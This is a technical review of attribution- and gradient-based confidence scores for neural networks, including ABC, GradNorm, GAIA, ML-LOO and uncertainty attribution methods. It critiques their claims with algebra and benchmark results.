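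The ABC paper overstates its case when it claims that ABC values correspond to probabilities and can therefore be compared between models. The score is the probability that an altered copy keeps its class, not that the prediction is correct. The perfect classifier with a single test made no errors, yet it had scores of both 0 and 1. The paper's two descriptions of the method also differ, as the main text weights features by their attributions and the appendix by $A_j/x_j$.

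The templates list "defeaters", reasons why a claim in the safety case might fail, and several of them apply to ABC. A guard may be too slow, and a vehicle may not have time for 150 extra passes through a network. The guard may not have been validated properly. It may also trip so often that it makes the wider system less safe, for example by making a car brake repeatedly for no reason. At the 0.85 threshold, ABC would have tripped on 30% of ordinary digits. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a guard can fail together with the sensor if both rely on the same data. ABC is more exposed to this than most guards because it relies on the network it is supposed to check.

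They also describe two rates that would suit a test of ABC, though the ABC paper reports neither. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong with a confidence above the threshold. The remaining accuracy rate is the share that it gets right with a confidence above the threshold. Suppose a guard accepts 700 of 1,000 predictions, and 690 of those are correct. The remaining error rate is then 1%, and the remaining accuracy rate is 69%. A designer can set a limit for the error rate, which measures the danger, and another for the accuracy rate, which measures the usefulness.

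### Reuse since 2019

As of October 2026, there appear to be no published independent replications of the ABC experiments and few direct successors. The clearest reuse is in telecommunications, where *TEFL* (Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis, 2022) builds ABC into the *training* of models for future 6G networks. An operator divides such a network into slices for different services, such as video or social media, and each model predicts how much processor capacity a slice needs. The inputs are traffic, signal quality, antenna use and the number of users.

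They made two changes. First, because the output is an amount rather than a class, an altered input conforms if the prediction stays within the range that the operator has promised the customer. Second, they turned the ratios into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the result depend on the ratios' overall size. Ratios of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, close to the original 2/3 and 1/3. But ratios of 0.02 and 0.01 give almost exactly 0.5 each, and ratios of 20 and 10 give the first feature a probability of almost 1.

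During training, the confidence has to stay above a minimum of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the slice. Roy and colleagues report that it ended above 90% for all three slices, that violations of the promised range came close to the 1% target, and that the score hardly changed when SHAP or gradient times input replaced integrated gradients. They conclude that the model is trustworthy. But a high ABC score is expected from a model trained to keep it high. Checking whether the score still tracks errors after such training would require comparing it with the model's actual errors.

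As printed, their formula for the score counts a prediction as conforming if it lies above the lower limit *or* below the upper limit, which is true of every number. The code presumably required both, since otherwise the confidence would always be 100%.

Roy and colleagues also found that about 60% of the attributions were above the mean. This shows that ABC lacked the concentration in their data that was meant to make it efficient, although they read it as support for concentrating on features with high attributions. When a few features have most of the attribution, they raise the mean and nearly all the others fall below it. For example, if 5 of 100 features have an attribution of 1 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.05 and only 5% lie above it.

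Researchers working on detecting misclassified inputs have settled on the measures that the ABC paper left out. *RAT* (2025) proposes a way to train networks so that their mistakes are easier to detect. It reports the AUROC, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and the area under the risk–coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes with the confidence threshold. It compares softmax confidence and three newer confidence scores, DOCTOR, ODIN and RelU, but does not include ABC.

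## Gradient and attribution statistics for detecting unfamiliar inputs

ABC has to build and classify many altered copies of each input. Other methods need less computation because they compute gradients or attributions once and reduce them to a single score, such as their total size or the share that are zero. Hardly any of these methods use integrated gradients. Researchers have mostly used the scores to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and sometimes to detect adversarial images or a model's mistakes on text. The scores differ in which function is differentiated, with respect to which variables, and in whether a large value indicates a familiar or an unfamiliar input.

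### Gradients with respect to the weights

Gradient-based attribution methods use gradients with respect to input features or hidden activations. Training instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows how to change the weights to fit an example better. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, reasoned that a trained network's weights should need little change to fit an input like its training data and much more to fit an unfamiliar one, so they treated a large gradient as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

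Computing a loss requires a label, which a new input doesn't have, so Lee and AlRegib use a "confounding label" that no training example had. In their main experiments, it marks every class as present. To fit this label to a familiar picture, the network would only need to connect its existing features to the label in a new way, but for an unfamiliar picture the network would also have to change the features. The method computes the squared length of the gradient separately for each set of weights and passes the list of values to a small detector network.

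For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0.932 against TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of other objects. A method based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's hidden activations lie from those of the training data, scored 0.971 and 0.997 on the same two datasets. The gradient detector also identified corrupted CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, even at the mildest level of corruption, but on traffic signs with the mildest noise its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

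These figures are hard to compare with those for other scores, because Lee and AlRegib trained the detector on examples from the same unfamiliar dataset they tested it on. Developers rarely know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input a deployed system will get. The detector also learns from labelled examples whether large or small gradients indicate unfamiliar inputs, so its success doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it.

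An experiment without the detector gives more direct support. A network trained on handwritten digits had much larger gradients for colour photographs than for digits. But part of this difference may arise because images of digits are mostly black. The gradient for a weight equals the signal sent back to it multiplied by the value that enters it, so unless preprocessing changes the zero values of black pixels, many of the first layer's gradients are zero for a digit whether or not the network has seen anything like it. The plots also show averages for each class, which overlap less than the values for individual images would.

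Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, instead treat large gradients as a sign that an input is familiar. Their score, GradNorm, is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal probabilities for all classes and the network's predicted probabilities. They take the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights only and add up the absolute values. GradNorm needs no trained detector and no examples of unfamiliar data.

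GradNorm was tested on a large network trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unfamiliar images: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. Averaged over the four sets, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.793 for softmax confidence and 0.827 for the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted 55% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 77% for softmax confidence and 71% for the energy score.

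Using the gradients of all layers instead of only the last layer raised GradNorm's false positive rate from 55% to 69%. GradNorm also performed worse on the largest networks, with an AUROC of 0.846 for one of the smaller networks in the family and 0.789 for the largest.

### Why a large gradient can mean either thing

The last layer shows how the direction can reverse. It computes each logit as $f_c = \sum_i W_{ic} h_i + b_c$, where $h$ is the list of features that enter the layer. The cross-entropy loss for a target distribution $t$ is $-\sum_c t_c \ln p_c$, and its derivative with respect to logit $f_c$ is $p_c - t_c$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to weight $W_{ic}$ is $h_i(p_c - t_c)$. Adding up the absolute values over all weights gives

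$$\sum_{i,c}|h_i(p_c - t_c)| = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_c |p_c - t_c|\Big)$$

The first factor on the right side measures the size of the features. The second measures how far the prediction is from the target, so whether it grows or shrinks with confidence depends on the target. GradNorm's target gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$, so a confident prediction is far from the target and produces a large gradient. If the target is instead the predicted class, as in ordinary training on a correctly classified example, the second factor becomes $2(1 - p_{\max})$, which is small for a confident prediction.

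Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, add a third target. Their score, ExGrad, averages the size of the gradient over all possible labels, weighting each label by the probability the network gives it. In the last layer, the output factor is $2\sum_c p_c(1 - p_c)$. The table gives the output factor for all three targets. Its ordinary fruit is the one from the toy classifier, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

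| Target | Ordinary fruit | Evenly split prediction | Certain prediction | Large factor suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (GradNorm) | 1.02 | 0 | 1.33 | familiar |
| Predicted class | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0 | unfamiliar |
| Labels weighted by the prediction (ExGrad) | 0.55 | 1.33 | 0 | unfamiliar |

When Huang and colleagues replaced their target with the predicted class, familiar images had smaller gradients, as the formula implies. The score also became much worse, with a false positive rate 48 percentage points higher on one set of scenes. Feature size probably contributes to the worse performance. Features tend to be larger for familiar images, which reinforces GradNorm's output factor but counteracts the output factor for the predicted class.

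The formula makes Lee and AlRegib's position harder to explain. With every class marked as present, their loss is the average of $-\ln p_c$ over the classes. If these are softmax probabilities, as Igoe and colleagues assume, this is GradNorm's loss apart from a constant, and the last layer's gradients should be larger for *confident* predictions. If the probabilities come from a separate sigmoid for each logit, the gradient depends on the absolute level of the logits, which softmax training leaves arbitrary. In either case, support for Lee and AlRegib's position has to come from the earlier layers or the size of the features.

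None of the three targets solves the problem of inputs far from the training data. The toy classifier has only one layer, so its features are weight and sugar. The ordinary fruit gets a GradNorm score of 2 × 1.02, or about 2. The fruit that is ten times heavier and sweeter gets 20 × 1.33, or about 27, so GradNorm rates it as far more familiar. The other two targets give this heavier, sweeter fruit a gradient near zero, which also counts as familiar.

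### Whether the gradients are needed

The same formula makes it possible to compute GradNorm without computing a gradient. One forward pass through the network gives the features and the probabilities, and the score is the product of two sums, one computed from each. Huang and colleagues derived this result and took it as an explanation of why gradients are informative. Igoe and colleagues conclude instead that the useful information was already in the features and the output.

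The test used the six ordered pairs of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with one dataset in each pair as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906. Its output factor alone, without the features, scored 0.935 and did better on five of the six pairs. ExGrad scored 0.925, and its output factor alone scored 0.933. Plain softmax confidence scored 0.932, higher than every gradient score tested.

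GradNorm's output factor is mathematically related to softmax confidence. If only the predicted class has a probability above $1/C$, the factor equals $2(p_{\max} - 1/C)$, so it ranks such inputs exactly as softmax confidence does.

On ImageNet, the size of the features did help. Softmax confidence scored 0.792 and GradNorm 0.864, but multiplying the energy score by the size of the features gave 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four sets of unfamiliar pictures. Measuring the size differently raised this to 0.917, although Igoe and colleagues chose that measure using the test data and acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

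ExGrad did poorly on ImageNet, scoring 0.694, probably in part because its two factors pull in opposite directions. Reversing the output factor so that both pointed the same way still gave only 0.748, so this can't be the whole reason. Igoe and colleagues suspect that the large number of classes plays a role.

They also tested the idea behind Lee and AlRegib's method, that unfamiliar inputs require new features. Adjusting the last layer can make a single input fit any label without learning anything general. To rule out this shortcut, they designed a loss that combines the new input with one training example from each class. If new features were the explanation, the gradients of the whole network should detect unfamiliar inputs better than those of the last layer. The whole-network gradients did worse, with an average AUROC of 0.787 against 0.925.

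This is good evidence against that explanation, though an unweighted sum over millions of weights could also hide a useful signal in the early layers. For the last layer, the case against gradients is conclusive because it follows from algebra. The algebra doesn't apply to gradients with respect to inputs or earlier activations, which depend on the layers in between and have no such simple formula.

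### GAIA

*GAIA* (2023) uses gradients of this other kind. It is based on the observation that heat maps usually highlight a familiar object but are often messy when the object is unfamiliar. The method tries to measure this messiness without drawing the heat map.

In a convolutional network, each layer produces a stack of feature maps, or channels. A channel is a grid of activations that shows how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. GAIA differentiates an output of the network with respect to every activation in these grids and calls the results attribution gradients. Unlike the attributions from integrated gradients, these are gradients taken at a single point, the actual input, with no baseline or path, and they don't add up to a change in output.

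#### The zero-deflation score

GAIA-Z, the zero-deflation score, takes the gradients of the predicted class's logit and computes the share that are nonzero in each channel. Unfamiliar images tend to have fewer zero gradients than familiar ones, so a large share suggests an unfamiliar input. GAIA-Z then squares the shares for the channels of all layers, adds them up and takes the square root. With only two channels, shares of 0.25 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.56, and shares of 0.75 and 0.5 would give 0.90.

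A gradient is exactly zero if, for example, every route from the activation to the logit goes through a ReLU unit that is switched off. GAIA-Z therefore measures roughly how many routes are open, regardless of how strong they are. Integrated gradients would lose most of this signal, because an average over 50 points is zero only if the gradient is zero at all of them or the values cancel.

The theoretical argument for GAIA-Z is weak, so the case for it is empirical. *GAIA* proves that a feature has zero importance if its gradient is zero *throughout* the analysis, which is essentially the dummy axiom. But GAIA-Z counts gradients that are zero at one point, including those of saturated features. The proof uses a Taylor expansion, which reconstructs a function from its derivatives at one point. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, an expansion at $x = 2$ predicts an output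 of 1 at $x = 0$, but the true output is 0.

#### The channel-wise average score

GAIA-A, the channel-wise average score, builds on GradCAM, which makes heat maps by weighting each channel by its average gradient and adding up the channels. In unfamiliar images, some of these averages are unusually large. GAIA-A splits the calculation at the last feature map:

- The inner part differentiates the last feature map with respect to the activations in an earlier channel and averages the gradients. A large value suggests an unfamiliar input.
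- The output part differentiates the sum of $\ln p_c$ over all classes with respect to the last feature map and averages the gradients. A large value suggests a *familiar* input.

GAIA-A scores each channel by dividing the absolute value of the inner part by the square root of the absolute value of the output part. It combines the channel scores in the same way as GAIA-Z, and a large total again means the input is unfamiliar.

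The opposite directions fit the earlier derivation. The sum of $\ln p_c$ is GradNorm's divergence multiplied by $-C$, plus a constant. The output part is therefore related to GradNorm, and dividing by it lowers the score when there is more evidence that the input is familiar.

#### Results

The tests used two networks for CIFAR-10, two for CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes) and one for ImageNet. For the CIFAR networks, the unfamiliar images came from SVHN, TinyImageNet, two sets of scenes and a set of textures. ImageNet had the same four unfamiliar sets as in the GradNorm paper. These are average AUROCs, and ReAct and ASH are rival methods that modify hidden activations before computing a score:

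| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | ImageNet, BiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| GradNorm | 0.714 | 0.643 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| ReAct | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.818 | 0.796 | 0.867 |
| ASH | 0.944 | 0.904 | 0.772 | 0.780 | 0.934 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.949 | 0.903 | 0.869 |
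| GAIA-A | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.864 | 0.934 | 0.919 |

GAIA has a large lead on the CIFAR datasets. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had a false positive rate of 3%, compared with 26% for ASH. On ImageNet, GAIA-A clearly beats GradNorm but not ASH, though ASH needs careful tuning, according to the paper.

GAIA-Z's results vary more between datasets than its averages show. On ImageNet, it wrongly accepted only 11% of textures but between 64% and 71% of the other unfamiliar pictures. With WideResNet-40 on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.97 against house numbers but 0.73 against TinyImageNet, where softmax confidence scored 0.78. TinyImageNet's photographs of objects are probably the most similar to CIFAR's. GAIA-Z may therefore react partly to an image's general look, such as its texture or contrast, rather than to whether the network was trained on that kind of object.

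GradNorm's results also show how much a ranking depends on the network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, Igoe and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.995 for GradNorm. *GAIA* reports 0.761 and 0.805 for GradNorm on the same datasets, with different networks.

In a separate comparison on ImageNet, Lee and AlRegib's method averaged 0.783 when its detector was trained with uniform noise instead of real unfamiliar images. This is far below the figures in their own paper, though ImageNet is a harder test.

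The GAIA paper lists batch processing as another advantage over GradNorm, because GradNorm has to process images one at a time to keep their weight gradients separate. But GradNorm can also process batches if it is computed from the features and probabilities.

#### What the ablations show

On ImageNet, GAIA-A reached an AUROC of 0.919 by combining its inner and output parts, compared with 0.846 for the inner part alone and 0.845 for the output part alone. Using only the predicted class, without splitting the calculation, gave 0.781. The inner part's contribution suggests that gradients inside the network carry some information beyond the last layer's features and the output. The paper doesn't check whether a simpler statistic of the same activations would do as well, though a similar check undermined GradNorm.

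GAIA detects unfamiliar inputs better when it uses deeper layers. For CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 0.671 with only the first of the network's four blocks of layers, 0.988 with only the last, and 0.993 with all four. On ImageNet, however, adding the earlier blocks made detection worse, and the main results use only the last block. GAIA-A's false positive rate there was 42% with all four blocks and 37% with only the last, both well below GradNorm's 55%. The choice of blocks is a hyperparameter, although the paper describes GAIA as having none, and the ablation measures its effect on the test datasets.

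GAIA also performs worse on vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. The paper's explanation is that the way transformers encode positions makes attribution difficult. GAIA-Z has a more basic problem because transformers usually replace ReLU with smooth activation functions, which rarely produce a gradient of exactly zero.

### Gradient scores in 2025

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) still treats large gradients as a sign of low confidence. Its method differentiates the network's output with respect to each layer's activations several times, with random noise added to the weights. It adds more noise when the input's features are far from the training average. It then uses the average size of the gradient in each layer to describe the input.

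The stated rationale for the method is that an uncertain model is more sensitive to small changes. But when training data are available, the final score is the distance between an input's gradient sizes and those typical of the training data. If a layer's gradients usually have a size of 5, a size of 2 is as suspicious as a size of 8. This sensibly avoids having to decide whether large gradients are good or bad.

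The last step rescales the distances within each batch to run from 0 to 1, so the least typical item always gets a confidence of 0, even if nothing in the batch is unusual. Gupta and colleagues use the score to select image regions for an explanation, not to reject inputs.

There is little recent evidence on how these scores compare with other OOD detectors. Capelli and colleagues compared their method, which looks for typical patterns in hidden activations, with softmax confidence, two scores computed from the softmax output, a Mahalanobis detector and feature squeezing, which compares predictions before and after filtering the image. None of these is a gradient norm or an attribution statistic, though three of them can use a gradient to change the input slightly before scoring it.

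### The dispersion of attributions in adversarial images

Adversarial images can produce unusual attributions even when they look ordinary to a person. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses leave-one-out attributions, which need no gradients. Each pixel value's attribution is the drop in the predicted class's probability when only that value is set to zero. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this takes 3,072 extra passes through the network.

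They noticed that these attributions vary more within an adversarial image than within a natural one. They measure this variation with the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of the attributions, and a large range suggests an attack.

Part of this signal may reflect low confidence, because softmax makes attributions for a probability smaller when the prediction is confident. With two classes and the other logit fixed at 0, lowering the predicted class's logit from 0.5 to 0 reduces its probability about eleven times as much as lowering it from 4 to 3.5. Many attacks stop just past the class boundary, where every pixel has this larger effect.

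The method's main weakness, which fits this explanation, is that the interquartile range fails to detect adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute leave-one-out attributions for neurons in the middle layers, on the theory that those layers still contain signs of conflict. A logistic regression, trained on natural and adversarial images, combines the ranges from all these neurons. This version is called ML-LOO, short for "multi-layer leave-one-out".

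After training on CIFAR-10 images altered by Carlini–Wagner attacks with mixed confidence levels, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.840 on new attacks of the same kind, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for three rival detectors. Its AUROC was 0.988 on high-confidence attacks but only 0.711 on low-confidence ones. A detector trained on one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack worked well on DeepFool (0.992) but less well on FGSM (0.796). At a threshold that flags 1% of natural images, it detected only 4% of the FGSM images.

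Yang and colleagues tried several attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and leave-one-out did best on every dataset. This may be because leave-one-out measures the effect of a change near the input, where adversarial images are unstable, while integrated gradients also includes gradients along the path from the baseline.

Their finding seems to conflict with the claim behind ABC that adversarial patches concentrate attributions on a few features, but they tested faint changes to many pixels and changes to scattered pixels, not patches. The interquartile range could also miss a patch entirely. If one pixel in eight has an attribution of 1 and the rest have 0, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 0, so the range is 0 too.

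### Classifiers that learn from attributions

All the scores so far reduce the attributions to a statistic chosen in advance. A second model can instead learn which attributions go with mistakes. Ye and Durrett (2021) did this for language models in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* They call the second model a calibrator, although it predicts whether an answer is correct and doesn't have to produce calibrated probabilities.

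The main model was RoBERTa, a language model that they trained to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a text. Its training data were questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD). They then tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar questions:

- SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. The sentence shares many words with the question but contains a wrong answer.
- TriviaQA uses texts from the web.
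- HotpotQA has many questions that require several steps of reasoning.

The calibrator works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every word with LIME or SHAP. Ye and Durrett ruled out integrated gradients because they assume that users have no access to the model's internals.
2. Label each word with its part of speech and whether it is in the question or the passage.
3. Add up the attributions for each kind of word, such as proper nouns in the question.
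4. Give these sums to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, along with the model's top five probabilities and some simple facts about the text.
5. Train the forest on 500 examples from the new domain, each marked as answered correctly or not.

The idea is that a model is more likely to get the answer wrong if it ignores the names in a question. For each kind of word, the forest learns whether large attributions are good or bad, so no one has to decide this.

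Ye and Durrett tested selective prediction, using the area under the curve of answer quality against the share of questions answered. The control in the table is the same forest with the same word categories and probabilities, but without attributions. These are averages over 20 random splits of the data, and higher is better:

| Confidence score | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
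| Model's own probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Forest without attributions | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Forest with SHAP attributions | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Forest with LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

This is a better test of attributions than the tests of the other scores, because the control already has the model's probabilities, so the improvement must come from what the attributions add. The improvement is large on SQuAD-Adv, where the attributions can show that the model relied on the misleading sentence. When the system answered only the quarter of questions it was most confident about, LIME raised the quality of its answers from 82.9 to 92.3 on a 100-point scale. On the two more natural datasets, the area increased by about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

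Unlike ABC and GradNorm, the calibrator also needs labelled examples from the new domain, and it has to run the model on many altered copies of each question to compute LIME and SHAP attributions.

*CATfOOD* (2023) extends the approach to models whose internals are available, using explanations based on attention and on gradients. Because adding up attributions by part of speech discards the meaning of the words, its calibrators also receive features computed from the model's internal representations of the words with high attributions.

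## Attributing uncertainty to input features

The scores discussed so far turn attributions into one number for a whole prediction. A doctor who learns that a network is unsure about a scan also needs to know which part of the scan to look at again. Integrated gradients can address that question if the output $F$ to explain is the uncertainty.

### Entropy inside the integral

For an ensemble whose average probability for class $k$ is $\bar p_k$, the total uncertainty is the entropy $H$ of these averages. Its aleatoric part $H_a$ is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and its epistemic part is the remainder, $H_e = H - H_a$. Each of these is a single number that changes smoothly with the input, so each can replace the logit in the formula for integrated gradients. For the total uncertainty,

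$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = -\sum_k (1 + \ln \bar p_k)\,\frac{\partial \bar p_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The aleatoric version computes the same gradient for each network separately and averages the results. Integrated gradients is linear, so a feature's epistemic attribution can be found without another integral by subtracting its aleatoric attribution from its total attribution.

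The toy fruit classifier is a single network, so all its entropy counts as aleatoric. Its entropy falls from 1.10 at a baseline of zeros to 0.52 at the ordinary fruit. Numerical integration attributes −0.46 of this change to weight and −0.11 to sugar. Both features make the prediction more certain, and weight accounts for most of the drop in entropy.

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty matters when networks disagree. Suppose a feature shifts the predictions of two networks by equal amounts in opposite directions. At the baseline, both assign 0.5 to each of two classes. At the input, one assigns 0.99 and 0.01, and the other assigns the reverse. The average prediction stays at 0.5 along the whole path, so the feature's attribution for total uncertainty is 0, but its aleatoric attribution is −0.64 and its epistemic attribution is 0.64. A map of total uncertainty would therefore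 omit the feature, even though the networks disagree about its effect.

### Why the usual baseline misleads

Suppose a network gives a black baseline image equal probabilities for ten classes. The entropy at the baseline is then $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural). If a photograph has an entropy of 0.5, its attributions must add up to 0.5 − 2.30 = −1.80, by completeness. Most of the map therefore shows what lowers the entropy from 2.30 to 0.5, but the user wanted to know why it is above 0.

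Morasso and colleagues recommend an equal-probability baseline for explaining predictions, but it is the worst possible baseline for explaining uncertainty because equal probabilities have the highest possible entropy. The natural baseline for uncertainty is an input for which the network's prediction has zero entropy. The attributions then add up to the full entropy of 0.5.

A reference that the network confidently assigns to a different class from the input causes another problem. Along a path from a clear picture of a cat to a clear picture of a dog, the entropy rises towards the class boundary and falls after it. The pixels' contributions sum to almost zero, but individual ones can be large, and they reflect the crossing of the boundary rather than uncertainty about the dog.

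### A reference image from a generative model

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2022) first applied plain integrated gradients to the entropy in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*. For one photograph in a dog-versus-cat classification task, the resulting map plausibly attributed the uncertainty to a leash and a human hand. But such maps did poorly in systematic tests, so the researchers changed both the baseline and the path.

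Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same kind of images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder $\psi$ turns a code back into an image. For an input $x$, the method has five steps:

1. Encode $x$ to get a starting code.
2. Search by gradient descent for a reference code $z^0$. Its decoded image should look like $x$, the code should stay among those that decode to realistic images, and the classifier should give almost all its probability to the class it predicted for $x$.
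3. Search again without the condition on the classifier, for a code $z$ that reproduces $x$ as closely as possible.
4. Move in a straight line from $z^0$ to $z$ and decode the points on the way. A short straight line between pixel values then connects the decoded copy $\psi(z)$ to the real $x$.
5. Integrate the gradient of the entropy along this path.

For an ambiguous 4, the reference would be a clearer 4, and the images in between would all look like digits. The step back from codes to pixels uses the chain rule. With $z(\alpha) = z^0 + \alpha(z - z^0)$, the attribution of pixel $i$ along the decoded part of the path is

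$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\big(\psi(z(\alpha))\big)\,\frac{d\,\psi_i(z(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor is how fast the entropy changes with the pixel, and the second is how fast the decoder changes that pixel as the code moves. This is an ordinary path method, so completeness holds. Since the reference has an entropy near zero, the attributions sum to approximately the entropy of $x$.

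The map now depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. For example, if the decoder could not reproduce a leash, the leash would appear only on the last, straight segment of the path, where the method is the same as plain integrated gradients.

#### Results

Perez and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and three questions about the celebrity portraits in CelebA: whether the person is smiling, has arched eyebrows or has bags under the eyes. In their main test, they blur the pixels that contribute most to the entropy and record the largest relative fall in entropy up to a given point. The table gives the average fall at the 5% mark, where a larger fall is better. CLUE, an older method, also searches for a similar image with less uncertainty, but it only compares the pixel values of the two images.

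| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Eyebrows | Eye bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, plain baseline | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.631 | 0.217 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.146 |
| IG, generated reference | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| Generated reference and path | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Blur IG | 0.102 | 0.076 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
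| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

On digits and clothing, the reference image accounts for the whole improvement, and a straight line from it does slightly better than the generated path. Perez and colleagues explain that the reference in these datasets is so close to the input that even a straight line stays among realistic images. The generated path helps on faces, but the gain is large only for the smile task. On the other two face tasks, combining a black and a white baseline comes within about 0.03 of the full method and needs no autoencoder.

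A second test starts from a blurred image and reveals pixels, starting with those that lower the entropy most. The full method came first or tied for first on all five tasks, but it led on the eyebrows task by only 0.429 to 0.422.

The autoencoder does not have to be very good. On digits, the fall at the 5% mark was 0.738 with codes of 4 numbers and 0.868 with codes of 32, and longer codes added little.

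### Sending uncertainty backwards through the network

Searching for two codes for every image is slow, and complex images are hard for a generative model to reproduce. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, therefore propose UA-Backprop, which needs neither a generative model nor a baseline. They set three requirements:

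- The attributions must add up to the measured uncertainty.
- No attribution may be negative, because flaws in the data can only add uncertainty.
- Small gradients must not make the map vanish or break up into scattered dots.

UA-Backprop traces the uncertainty back to the pixels in three stages. The entropy is a sum with one term per class, and the first stage assigns each class its own term. For the ordinary fruit, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the terms are 0.143 for apple, 0.248 for pear and 0.133 for plum. For epistemic uncertainty, each class is assigned its term in $H$ minus its average term in $H_a$, and this difference is never negative.

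Each class then passes its amount on to the logits. The share of class $j$'s amount that goes to logit $i$ is

$$c_{j \to i} = \frac{\exp\big((\delta_{ij} - p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\delta_{jk} - p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The numerator contains the gradient of the softmax, and the fraction makes the shares add up to 1. With $\tau = 0.55$, the value that Wang and colleagues use for colour images, the apple, pear and plum logits receive 0.075, 0.256 and 0.193.

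Finally, Wang and colleagues distribute each logit's share of the uncertainty over the pixels, using a separate map for each logit. They make these maps with FullGrad, which combines the gradients for the input with those for the network's biases, and apply another softmax so that each map sums to 1. They then add the maps, weighting each by its logit's share, and average the result over the networks.

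#### What the requirements are worth

UA-Backprop satisfies completeness because it rescales every stage, so completeness means much less here than it does for integrated gradients, where it follows from calculus and the attributions add up to the actual change in output. Random positive numbers that add up to 1 would satisfy the first two requirements just as well as the logit maps do.

The last softmax also gives every pixel a positive share, including pixels that have no effect on the network's output. This conflicts with the claim that the method assigns zero to such features, although their shares may be tiny.

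Banning negative attributions is a choice about what to explain. Weight and sugar both make the toy classifier more certain, and a map without negative values cannot show that. This hardly matters to a user who only wants to find flaws in an image. But the ban automatically excludes integrated gradients, so the method's failure to meet it is not evidence that the new maps are more accurate.

#### The comparison with integrated gradients

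The tests used ensembles of five networks and measured epistemic uncertainty, because blurring an image is likely to raise the aleatoric kind. Wang and colleagues picked the most uncertain images in each dataset, blurred the top-ranked pixels and recorded the largest relative fall in uncertainty. These are median results with up to 2% of the pixels blurred, except for the last column, which averages the results for 2% and 5%:

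| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.195 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.434 | 0.632 | 0.159 | 0.649 | 0.559 |
| Blur IG | 0.305 | 0.693 | 0.184 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
| FullGrad | 0.691 | 0.555 | 0.156 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| CLUE | 0.614 | 0.291 | 0.074 | 0.171 | 0.394 |

UA-Backprop has the best average, but it does not consistently outperform integrated gradients, contrary to the claim in the paper's text. Integrated gradients does better on SVHN and slightly better on CIFAR-10. Its average is lower mainly because of MNIST, where the test may have put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues started its path from a white image, and MNIST digits are white on black, so the strokes got almost no attribution.

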